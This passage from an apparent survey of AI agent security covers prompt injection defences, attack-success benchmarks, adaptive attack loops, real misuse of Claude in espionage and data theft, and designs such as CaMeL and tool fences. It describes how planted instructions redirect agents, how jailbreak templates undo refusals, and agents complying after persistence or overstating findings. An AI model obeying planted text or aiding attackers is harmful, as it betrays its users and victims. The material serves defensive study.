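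This training helps. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against injections in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). But Ye and colleagues believe current models mostly learn what known attacks look like, rather than how to recognise where text comes from, which would protect them against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file will also distrust such requests from its own user, so better security of this kind makes it less useful.

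Their probes can test whether training has taught a model to recognise sources. If it has, the model should no longer internally represent a command inside tool tags as coming from the user. Ye and colleagues ran this test only on open models, so it is unclear whether the most resistant commercial models have learned to tell sources apart or were merely trained on many more attacks.

### People fall for tricks too

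Employers trust people with email and money even though fraudsters sometimes deceive them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies this reasoning to agents. A customer service worker can issue refunds, and some customers will lie or make threats to get them. The company gives the worker rules but expects some lies to succeed, so its software also caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI argues that agents need similar limits, especially because the most effective injections increasingly resemble the tricks used to manipulate people. One looked like a routine email about restructuring at work, which a filter would struggle to tell from a genuine email. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a person would.

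The comparison with employees is a good answer to anyone who demands an agent that nobody can ever deceive, since no employee meets that standard. It is less convincing as a reason to give agents the same access as employees. The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that people can learn to spot scams, whereas only OpenAI can repair its agent, and that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. Attacks on agents are also easier to repeat, because everyone who uses the same model has an agent with the same weaknesses, while a lie that fools one clerk may not fool the next. An attacker can test an attack on their own account before sending it to thousands of strangers.

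### Removing one of three abilities

The customer service worker is safe to employ partly because the job comes with limited powers. Willison offers a simple way to decide which powers an agent shouldn't have together. He calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

An attacker can use untrusted content to give the agent an instruction, the agent's access to private data to find something worth stealing, and its ability to send data out to collect it. Even an agent that can't send email can leak data if it can load an image from an address the attacker chooses, or show the user a link to click, because the address can contain the stolen data. Willison dismisses filters that catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Companies have usually responded to reported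 attacks by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, but users can restore it when they combine tools from different suppliers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in any session: process untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work without supervision. The third item is broader than Willison's version, since an agent that can delete files can do harm without communicating externally.

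Meta's example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties. A spammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction to collect private emails and forward them. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, Email-Bot reads the spam, searches the inbox for private emails and sends them to the spammer.

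Suppose Email-Bot can't message anyone new until the user approves the draft. It still reads the spam, and it may still follow the hidden instruction to gather the private emails. But the result is a draft addressed to a stranger, which the user can decline to send. This protection doesn't require the model to notice the attack. Meta also describes how to remove either of the other two properties, each with a different drawback for the user.

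| Property removed from Email-Bot | How | Where the attack stops | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only messages from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | The model finds nothing worth stealing | Help that depends on past mail |
| Free communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after approval | The stolen emails stay in a draft | Replies without supervision |

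None of these options is completely secure. A trusted friend may forward a stranger's message or lose control of their account. Meta warns that users may approve a request without reading it, and that an agent that follows the rule can still give them false information from planted text. Like other safeguards against third parties, the rule does not protect against a malicious user.

An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. Meta suggests that the agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. By then it may have read a planted instruction, but it cannot send out what it finds. This works for research that ends in a private report, but not for a task where the agent must read a customer's complaint, check the account and reply.

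Browser agents are hard to fit within the rule because all three properties are part of their appeal. OpenAI's agent in Atlas reads web pages, can use the accounts its user has logged in to, and can click and type. OpenAI advises people to keep it logged out when a task doesn't need their accounts, to check its requests for confirmation carefully, and to give it specific tasks instead of telling it to do whatever their email requires. This advice makes a general-purpose agent safer by narrowing how people use it. Meta accepts that some of the most wanted uses don't fit the rule, such as an agent meant to work in the background without stopping to ask for approval.

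## How often do safeguards fail when agents are attacked?

Anyone who gives an agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages accepts some chance that an attack will work. Since 2024 researchers have tried to measure how often attacks succeed, both when users ask an agent to do harm and when third parties plant instructions in what it reads. Their figures range from 0% to nearly 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

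### Does refusal carry over from chat to action?

Developers first trained models to refuse harmful requests in conversations, where the worst result was harmful text. In 2024, two groups of researchers tested whether models still refused when given tools.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), by the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and others, contains 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In each task, a user openly asks for something harmful that takes several tool calls, such as ordering a forged passport. The tools are imitations, so nothing happens outside the test. The researchers wrote a checklist for each task and gave partial credit for each step the agent completed. The harm score is the average of these results. The attacker either made the request plainly or put it inside a ready-made jailbreak template,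 which was the same for every task.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refusals, plain request | Harm score, with template | Refusals, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |

A single generic jailbreak template undid most of the refusals. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) cites AgentHarm as evidence that agents can still carry out a coherent harmful plan after a jailbreak. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because an agent has to call the right tools in the right order, while a chatbot jailbreak can count as successful even if the answer rambles.

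The Gemini row shows that a low harm score isn't always reassuring. With the template, Gemini refused least often but also did the least harm. If refused tasks score zero, GPT-4o and Claude completed over 80% of the checklist on the tasks they accepted, and Gemini completed about 58%. Gemini seems to have done less harm because it was worse at the tasks, and that protection disappears as models improve.

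Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) compared the same models as chatbots and as browser agents in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*. They collected 100 harmful behaviours that involve a web browser and found that the agents went along with requests the chatbots refused. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours, and one built on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63. These figures count attempts, so they don't measure how much harm the agents would have managed to do.

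A likely explanation is that a browser agent's prompt is very different from the conversations in which the model learned to refuse. It is mostly page code and lists of permitted actions, and the harmful step may be a click. Ying and colleagues describe a similar gap in prompt injection, where agents can often recognise a planted instruction when asked whether there is one, yet obey it during a task.

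### How newer models respond to malicious users

Later models do better on the 2024 tests. For example, xAI reported in August 2025 that Grok 4 complied with 14% of AgentHarm's requests. That is far below GPT-4o's harm score without a jailbreak, although a harm score, unlike a compliance rate, gives partial credit.

Developers also run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on malicious uses of coding agents and of agents that operate a computer, and on whether it would run an influence operation by itself. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its recent predecessors, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful chat requests somewhat more often. Developers have to test both chat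 and agent use, because models in 2024 refused less reliably when acting as agents than in chat, whereas the decline in Mythos 5.1 was in chat.

OpenAI reports a large improvement within one year in how often its models refuse to help with cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra also holds up better over longer sequences of actions. However, the company chose the jailbreaks, and an outsider who wanted one particular piece of help would keep trying new wordings to find one that the model doesn't refuse.

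A company's product may behave quite differently from the model inside it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biological screening when the external classifiers were switched off. Every version with the full production safeguards refused all of these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all even without the classifiers.

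A customer would never have noticed the fault, because the classifiers compensated for it. Defence in depth worked as intended, but for a time one layer provided nearly all the protection on that task. The incident shows the value of testing the layers separately. It is less informative about agents in particular, since the benchmark tested refusal of requests.

Like Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.2 passes many flagged questions to weaker models instead of refusing them. In most Claude applications these are Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If an attacker gets an answer after such a switch, a tester has to decide whether to count it as a success against Fable. Counting it would overstate the attacker's gain, but ignoring it would leave out any help the weaker model gave.

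### Attackers who can adapt

AgentHarm fixed its template before the test began. Real attackers can see what fails and try something else, and two studies in 2025 let attackers do this.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in spring 2025. Participants competed for prizes by trying to make 22 agents break stated policies in 44 realistic settings, for instance by getting an agent to reveal private data or make a forbidden payment. They could act as a malicious user or plant instructions in material the agents would read.

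Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3.4%, succeeded. Even at that low rate, nearly all the agents broke most of their policies within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others. Robustness had little to do with a model's size, its general ability or how much computing it did before answering. On this evidence, developers in 2025 couldn't expect more capable models to resist attacks better.

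*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences instead of agents. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues then attacked each defence with methods tuned to it. The general procedure was a loop:

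1. A program proposes a batch of attacks.
2. It runs them against the defended model.
3. It scores how close each attack came to the goal.
4. It uses the scores to produce a better batch, and starts again.

These attacks succeeded on more than 90% of targets for most of the defences. The researchers also invited over 500 people to attack the defences by hand, and participants got past all of them.

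One of the defences was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Ying and colleagues tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents work in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office settings. Against seven ready-made attacks, the attack success rate per case was between 0.15% and 1.33%. Nasr and colleagues' search raised the rate above 95% on the same benchmark. The two teams may have used different models, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

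Some of the 12 defences may still be useful in practice. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers many attempts and feedback, and nobody was watching for the thousands of failures that came before a success. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for these failures and close accounts. It would also use several layers of defence, while published defences are usually single layers. But the study undermines the usual evidence for a new defence, which is a table of low success rates for attacks that existed before it.

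AgentVisor, the checker that Ying and colleagues propose, reduced the attack success rate to 0.65% on average. The researchers deliberately left out attacks that a program optimises against its target, arguing that such attacks take a lot of computation and often don't work on other targets. The checker never receives the raw web page, which is a good reason to expect it to do better than spotlighting against an adaptive attacker, but the experiments don't test this.

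### Prompt injection in the newest models

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on prompt injection, and they show a steep improvement and wide variation within a single model. Each rate in the table is the share of targets on which the attacker succeeded at least once within the stated number of attempts.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
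| The same | 10 | 33.6% |
| The same | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026), operating a computer by its screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding agent, safeguards on or off | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 (2026), Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 (June 2026), Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026), Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.6% |
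| Opus 5 (2026), Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates as high as 92% for competing models at the time. The figures after 15 attempts are also from The Decoder. VentureBeat published the screen-based results from Anthropic's February card, and SuperAlign, a security blog, adds the coding result.

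The February results are the most instructive because attacks on the same model never succeeded when it worked as a coding agent, but succeeded more than half the time when it operated a computer by its screen. The coding agent worked in a terminal under tight constraints, while the other agent had to interpret whatever appeared on the screen, including text and images that anyone could have put on a page. How secure Opus 4.6 is therefore depends on what a customer uses it for.

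The safeguards around the model gave limited protection. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded against 57.1% of targets with the safeguards, compared with 78.6% without them. The safeguards might help more in practice, since 200 attempts on one target would be easy to notice.

By summer 2026, failure rates were much lower. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's result on Gray Swan's benchmark as the best yet, and Opus 5 has since beaten it. In the 2025 competition, nearly all the agents broke most of their policies within 100 attempts. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded against one target in fifty after 15 attempts. The attacks and tasks differed, so these results don't measure the size of the improvement, but training against injections clearly works on the kinds of attack that Gray Swan collects.

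In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios. That is too few scenarios to rule out a low success rate, although The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. If attacks succeeded in 1% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still record no successes 27% of the time (0.99^129). With a success rate of 2.3%, this would happen about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, but adaptive attackers look for whatever the sample missed.

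In OpenAI's tests, instructions planted by a stranger succeeded more often than users' attempts to override the developer, even though the company trains specifically against planted instructions. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against planted instructions and, as Cross reports, 99.99% against users' override attempts, so it failed nearly 300 times as often against planted instructions (2.87%, compared with 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern in the previous generation, where attacks rarely worked through the chat but worked more often through tools and outside content.

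GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not comparable because the two companies used different attacks, tasks and rules for counting attempts.

### Long tasks and connected tools

Most of these tests involve one hostile passage in one short task. Agents now work for hours, remember earlier sessions, and connect to tools written by strangers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside programs. Each of these gives an attacker another way in, and newer benchmarks cover them one at a time. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, used four benchmarks to test a single defence:

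| Benchmark | Where the attacker plants the instruction | Why the agent may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | In material that a tool returns | It looks like part of the task |
| MCPTox | In the description of a tool | The agent reads it before any tool has run |
| ASB | In the agent's stored memory | It returns in a later session, when its source is no longer obvious |
| AgentLAB | Across several records | Each record justifies one small step, and the harmful step comes only after several legitimate ones |

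On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded in 21.2% of cases against an undefended agent built on the Chinese model Qwen3-max. Li and colleagues warn that an agent that does well on one of these benchmarks may not resist the attacks in the others. Similarly, Jin and colleagues cite MCP-SafetyBench, whose designers found that tasks spread over several tool servers and many turns carry risks that isolated injection tests don't capture.

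The AgentLAB attacks fall between fixed and adaptive. A team of models refines each attack in advance, and the testers then freeze it. The attack can be very effective against the agent it was refined on, but it can't adapt to a defence added later. A defence that scores well on AgentLAB has therefore passed a harder test than stock phrases, but an easier one than the loop that Nasr and colleagues used.

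Long tasks also make some attacks hard to notice. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but a planted message supplies a different account. The agent still calls the payment tool and pays $100, so a monitor that checks only which tools the agent uses would record a normal run.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, and software, rather than another model, checks whether they succeeded. PromptArmor describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them. But if the claim is right, no attack succeeded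 in any other benchmark tried on Gemini 4 Carbon, partly because of how those benchmarks chose their attacks.

### How one agent can score 1% and 60%

Four choices explain most of the disagreement between published figures.

The number of attempts matters most, but success rises more slowly with repetition than it would if attempts were independent. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on 38% of targets and 100 attempts on 99%. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%, evidently because some targets were much harder than others and remained hard after repeated attempts.

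The choice of attack can matter nearly as much. Ying and colleagues ran seven fixed attacks on the same undefended agent in AgentDojo. Six of them succeeded in between 2.13% and 3.57% of cases. The seventh, which presents the planted instruction as important, succeeded in 45.14%. A company that tested only the first six could have truthfully reported that its agent resisted more than 96% of attacks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a study of 14 models that used adaptive attacks and isolated one variable at a time, which is how to find out what causes such a difference.

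It also matters what the testers attacked. The same name can refer to a model alone, a model with classifiers, or a complete product with account checks, as the SecureBio tests showed.

Finally, researchers disagree about what counts as harm. Kumar and colleagues counted attempts, *AgentHarm* gave partial credit, and PromptArmor counted only attacks that reached the attacker's goal. Language models are also prone to error when they judge whether an attack succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a text-only study of two Claude models, therefore had every apparent success judged a second time.

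A hypothetical agent shows how much these choices can change the score. Suppose an attacker could target it in 100 tasks. In 40 of them, the attack never works. In each of the other 60, every attempt has a 1 in 60 chance of making the agent open a private file and prepare to send it to the attacker. In a quarter of those cases, the agent sends the file.

| How a researcher tests the agent | Attack success rate per task |
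|---|---|
| One attempt at each task | 1% |
| Ten attempts, after which the company closes the account | 9% |
| 300 attempts | 60% |
| 300 attempts, but one success per task, counted only if the file leaves | 15% |
| Ten attempts with an adapted attack that works one time in five on the 60 weak tasks | 54% |

The agent is the same in every row, and the figure that applies depends on the attacks it faces. The first is about right for someone who occasionally receives a mass-mailed attack, and the third for a bank facing a determined attacker. Closing accounts after ten attempts keeps the figure low in the second row, but it helps much less against prompt injection than against a malicious user, because someone planting instructions can practise on their own account first. In the last row, a well-prepared attacker does almost as well in ten attempts as a careless one does in 300.

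A safeguard that keeps the attack success rate low can also prevent the agent from doing useful work. In Ying and colleagues' comparison, a filter using a small classifier called DeBERTa kept the success rate of six of the seven attacks below 0.3%. But with no attack under way, the agent completed 40% of its tasks with the filter and 85% without it. An attack success rate means little unless researchers also report how much useful work the agent still does.

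### Misuse outside the laboratory

A few companies that run models have published accounts of real attacks they have seen. The best known, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), gives more detail on the case mentioned earlier, in which attackers passed off small pieces of an operation as defensive work.

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools, most of them freely available, and used it against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, among others. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

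The attackers broke into only a small number of the thirty targets. Claude sometimes hindered them by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days tracing its extent, banned the accounts and warned the victims. The safeguards failed to prevent the intrusions, but monitoring ended the campaign.

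Much of this rests on Anthropic's word. The company didn't publish technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, that would let other defenders check its account, and several security researchers criticised it for that. It also didn't explain how it measured the 80% to 90%. Its announcement first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which it later corrected to thousands in total, often several per second. These problems make it hard to assess how autonomous the campaign was, which was the striking part of the claim, but they aren't a reason to think the campaign was invented.

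An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, but its report doesn't establish how much the criminal collected.

Some early reports in 2026 came from outsiders, who could see things that the model's maker couldn't. In February, Amazon's security team described a Russian-speaking group, or possibly one person, who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon discovered the operation because the attacker had left plans and code on a server that anyone could open. The attacker got in through login pages that were exposed to the internet and had weak passwords, without finding any new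 flaws, and usually moved on when a target was better protected.

Amazon concluded that AI had let someone with limited skill work on a scale that would once have taken a larger team. That is plausible, and it would count as added risk even though each step was elementary. Amazon could see the results of the attack and some of the planning, but it could not test how the campaign would have gone without AI. Criminals were also automating password guessing long before language models existed.

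The same month, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, according to the Israeli security firm Gambit Security. Claude at first objected to the requests but complied as the hacker persisted, which is consistent with the laboratory results for repeated attempts. Anthropic said it had investigated and banned the accounts. Some of the agencies denied any breach, so what the hacker took remains disputed.

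Google's threat researchers were less alarmed that February. They reported that state-backed groups were using Google's Gemini models for research, for writing deceptive messages and for help with code, but they had seen none of these groups gain an ability that fundamentally changed the threat. Their assessment may differ from Anthropic's because the two companies looked at different times, or because different attackers prefer different models. The companies may also have judged the threat by different standards, since a tool that does a skilled hacker's routine work much faster can matter a great deal without giving the hacker any new ability.

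These reports can't provide a real-world attack success rate. They cover only attackers who were caught, often through their own carelessness. They leave out people who gave up after an agent refused similar requests, and those who succeeded without being noticed. In the cases with known outcomes, the result depended heavily on the target. The same agent that stole the data from a poorly protected network failed against a well-protected one.

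## Can limits on tools contain a model that has been deceived?

Ordinary software can limit what a deceived agent can do, much as a well-protected network limits what intruders can do after they get in. Developers who take this approach accept that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they use a separate program to allow or block each action the model proposes. The program checks the action and where the data in it came from, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack, and more persuasive wording doesn't change the decision.

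Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Meta's Rule of Two applies this by taking a whole ability away from the agent for a session. Other designs let an agent read strangers' text, use private data and send messages in the same task, but control how data moves between those steps.

### Planning before reading

In April 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives the contents of an email or web page. A quarantined model reads those contents but has no tools. The privileged model can then have the software show the user "email summary 1" without reading the summary.

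Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and closed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, an attacker could deceive the quarantined model into returning the wrong email address. The privileged model would then send a private document there without ever having read the attack. Their system, CaMeL, works in four steps:

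1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of Python. This plan sets out the tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. When a line needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and must return it in a fixed form, such as an email address.
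3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Security engineers call this information-flow tracking.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. Policies are also short programs.

An injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) put it in *CaMeLoT*. It can't give the privileged model new instructions.

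### How a hidden instruction fails

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Several people can edit the notes. Under the email policy, the agent can send a document only to people who already have permission to read it, unless the user approves.

| Line of the plan | What carries it out | What the labels record |
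|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | A search tool | The text comes from a file that others can edit |
| Extract Bob's address | The quarantined model | The address comes from the notes |
| Extract the document's name | The quarantined model | The name comes from the notes |
| Fetch the document | A storage tool | The document's readers are the user, Bob and two colleagues |
| Send the document to the address | The email tool, after the policy check | |

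An attacker edits the notes to include an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to an outside address. The instruction may completely deceive the quarantined model, but that model has no email tool, and no line of the plan opens the inbox.

A cleverer attacker writes that Bob has a new address and gives their own. The quarantined model is deceived and returns the attacker's address, which has the right form. But at the plan's last line, the policy checks the address against the document's list of readers and doesn't find it. The interpreter then stops the email, or shows the user the address and asks for approval.

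The same policy also stops some legitimate requests. If Bob really has changed his address, or nobody has given him permission to read the document, the interpreter stops the email as it would for the attacker.

### What CaMeL costs and guarantees

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but later tests by other teams show that its policies reduce the number of tasks it completes. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 37.5% of the benchmark's banking tasks with its policies on, about half as many as with them off.

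Li and colleagues, who designed ToolFence, also re-tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, as did Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *PACE*. Each team compared CaMeL with its own system. Each pair of figures in the table gives the attack success rate per attacked case, then the share of tasks completed.

| Test and model | No defence | CaMeL | The team's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence test, Qwen3-max | 21.2% / 66.3% | 0% / 43.1% | 0% / 64.3% |
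| PACE test, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0% / 59.7% |
| PACE test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| PACE test, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

CaMeL left many more tasks unfinished in both tests, but the results differ on how well it stopped attacks. The ToolFence figures are averages over six attacks, while the PACE figures are for the worst group of attacks. That can't explain the whole difference, because an average of 0% means all six attacks failed. The PACE attacks were also much stronger, since they nearly always worked on two of the undefended models. Even so, persuasive text should matter only where the policies let a changed value through, so gaps in the policies that the PACE team gave CaMeL may explain some of the successful attacks.

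On 200 AgentDojo cases, CaMeL was also slower than the undefended agent, averaging 82 seconds per case compared with 6, because the privileged model often had to rewrite its plan.

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly and the policies forbid everything that would do harm. Planted text then can't add a tool call to the plan or move labelled data anywhere the policies forbid, but it can still put a false value into a call the policies allow.

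The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The LLMbda paper reports unexpected behaviour in how CaMeL's interpreter passes labels from one value to another. It also notes that when a plan fails and the privileged model tries again, the new attempt starts without labels, even though error messages from the failed one influence the new plan. CaMeL censors those messages to reduce the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee. The paper proves its own interpreter correct. An agent using that interpreter completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

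CaMeL can also abandon a task halfway, since it checks each call only when the plan reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path through the plan", and a tainted value is one that may come from an untrusted source. If some path breaks the rule, the software finds such a path and gives it to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans because it doesn't work out how many times a loop will run. CaMeL handles any rule that depends on values known only when the plan runs.

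### Measuring an agent against one that never obeys

A label policy has to state what an agent may disclose, but a useful agent discloses things all the time. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests tells strangers when its user is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines security without a list of permitted disclosures. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and controls but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

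Suppose an attacker sends the same text to an agent in two runs that differ only in the user's private data, which is s₁ in one run and s₂ in the other. If the attacker sees different messages come back, the agent leaks the pair (s₁, s₂). An agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair,

the agent leaks (s₁, s₂) ⇒ the reference agent leaks (s₁, s₂)

The attacker may need to send the reference agent different text to make it leak the same pair. If a planted instruction makes the meeting assistant send its user's calendar, the agent is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have got the calendar with a genuine meeting request. The agent isn't relatively secure if an instruction makes it also send a password reset code, because no email would get the reference agent to send the code.

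Dongol proves that one simple control, called a fence, is enough for this kind of security. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool that a planted instruction could call. For example, an agent might look up an account number, then read an email and summarise it for its user. An instruction planted in the email tells the agent to load a web address that contains the account number. The agent lost its web tool when it opened the email, so the software silently refuses the call. The reference agent never makes such a call, and the attacker sees nothing in either case.

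The proof generalises this example. Whenever the deceived agent makes an injected call, the fence blocks it and the reference agent waits. At every other step, the two agents do the same thing. So for every run of the deceived agent, there is a run of the reference agent that looks the same to the attacker.

The theorem holds for any plan and however the model interprets the text it reads, but it has conditions:

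- Each planted instruction causes a single tool call, and the fence covers every tool it could call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it can't decide when to obey by looking at a secret or reacting to a refusal.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. A difference only in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak.
- The task ends. For tasks that may run forever, the model must also not keep obeying planted instructions without end.

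The proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL has verified the theorem. Claude helped write the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines with the definitions and examples. Dongol also used the framework to judge 25 small example agents, and several results show how easily a sensible control can fail.

| Control | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses its email tool after reading an untrusted email | Leaks | The model can send private data from memory before the tool goes |
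| The user approves the next email, whatever it says | Leaks | An injected email can use up the approval |
| The user approves the exact email | Secure, unless the attacker sees timing | An injected email goes out only if it is identical to the approved one |
| Labels follow data, but the plan branches on a labelled answer | Leaks | The agent sends a harmless 1 or 0, and the choice reveals the secret |
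| Software marks untrusted text for the model | Leaks | The model may ignore the marks |

The branching example applies to CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode meant to prevent this leak, but Dongol hasn't yet analysed it.

Even a refusal can leak information if the agent or attacker sees it. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how a message saying that the agent lacks permission to read a file confirms that the file exists.

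A relatively secure agent can still leak more than its plan would. Suppose the plan is to tell a correspondent whether one guess at a PIN is right. If an injection makes the agent reveal the whole PIN, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two PINs there is some guess that would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version that excludes this case, and the fence meets it too. An agent that refuses every call also counts as relatively secure, so the definition must be paired with a test of whether the agent can do its job. The email summariser can still do its job behind a fence, but an agent that has to reply to the email would lose the tool it needs.

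A larger restriction is that Dongol's framework covers only agents that make a plan before they read anything untrusted. It excludes ordinary agents, which have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. It also excludes attacker-run search engines and attacks that make an agent do harm without revealing a secret.

### Checking the details of each call

A fence removes a tool, while an authorisation system leaves the tool in place and checks how the agent uses it. These checks matter when an attacker tries to make the agent misuse a tool it needs for its task, for example by planting a message that redirects a $100 payment to another account.

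In ToolFence, a language model writes a list of permissions after seeing only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. A permission to pay a bill might allow one payment of $100 to the account named in a particular file. Ordinary software then checks every proposed call against the list, looking at the tool, the stage of the task, the number of uses left and each sensitive input, which must match an approved value or come from an approved source. If the agent needs something that isn't on the list, a separate model reviews the agent's request and may add a permission.

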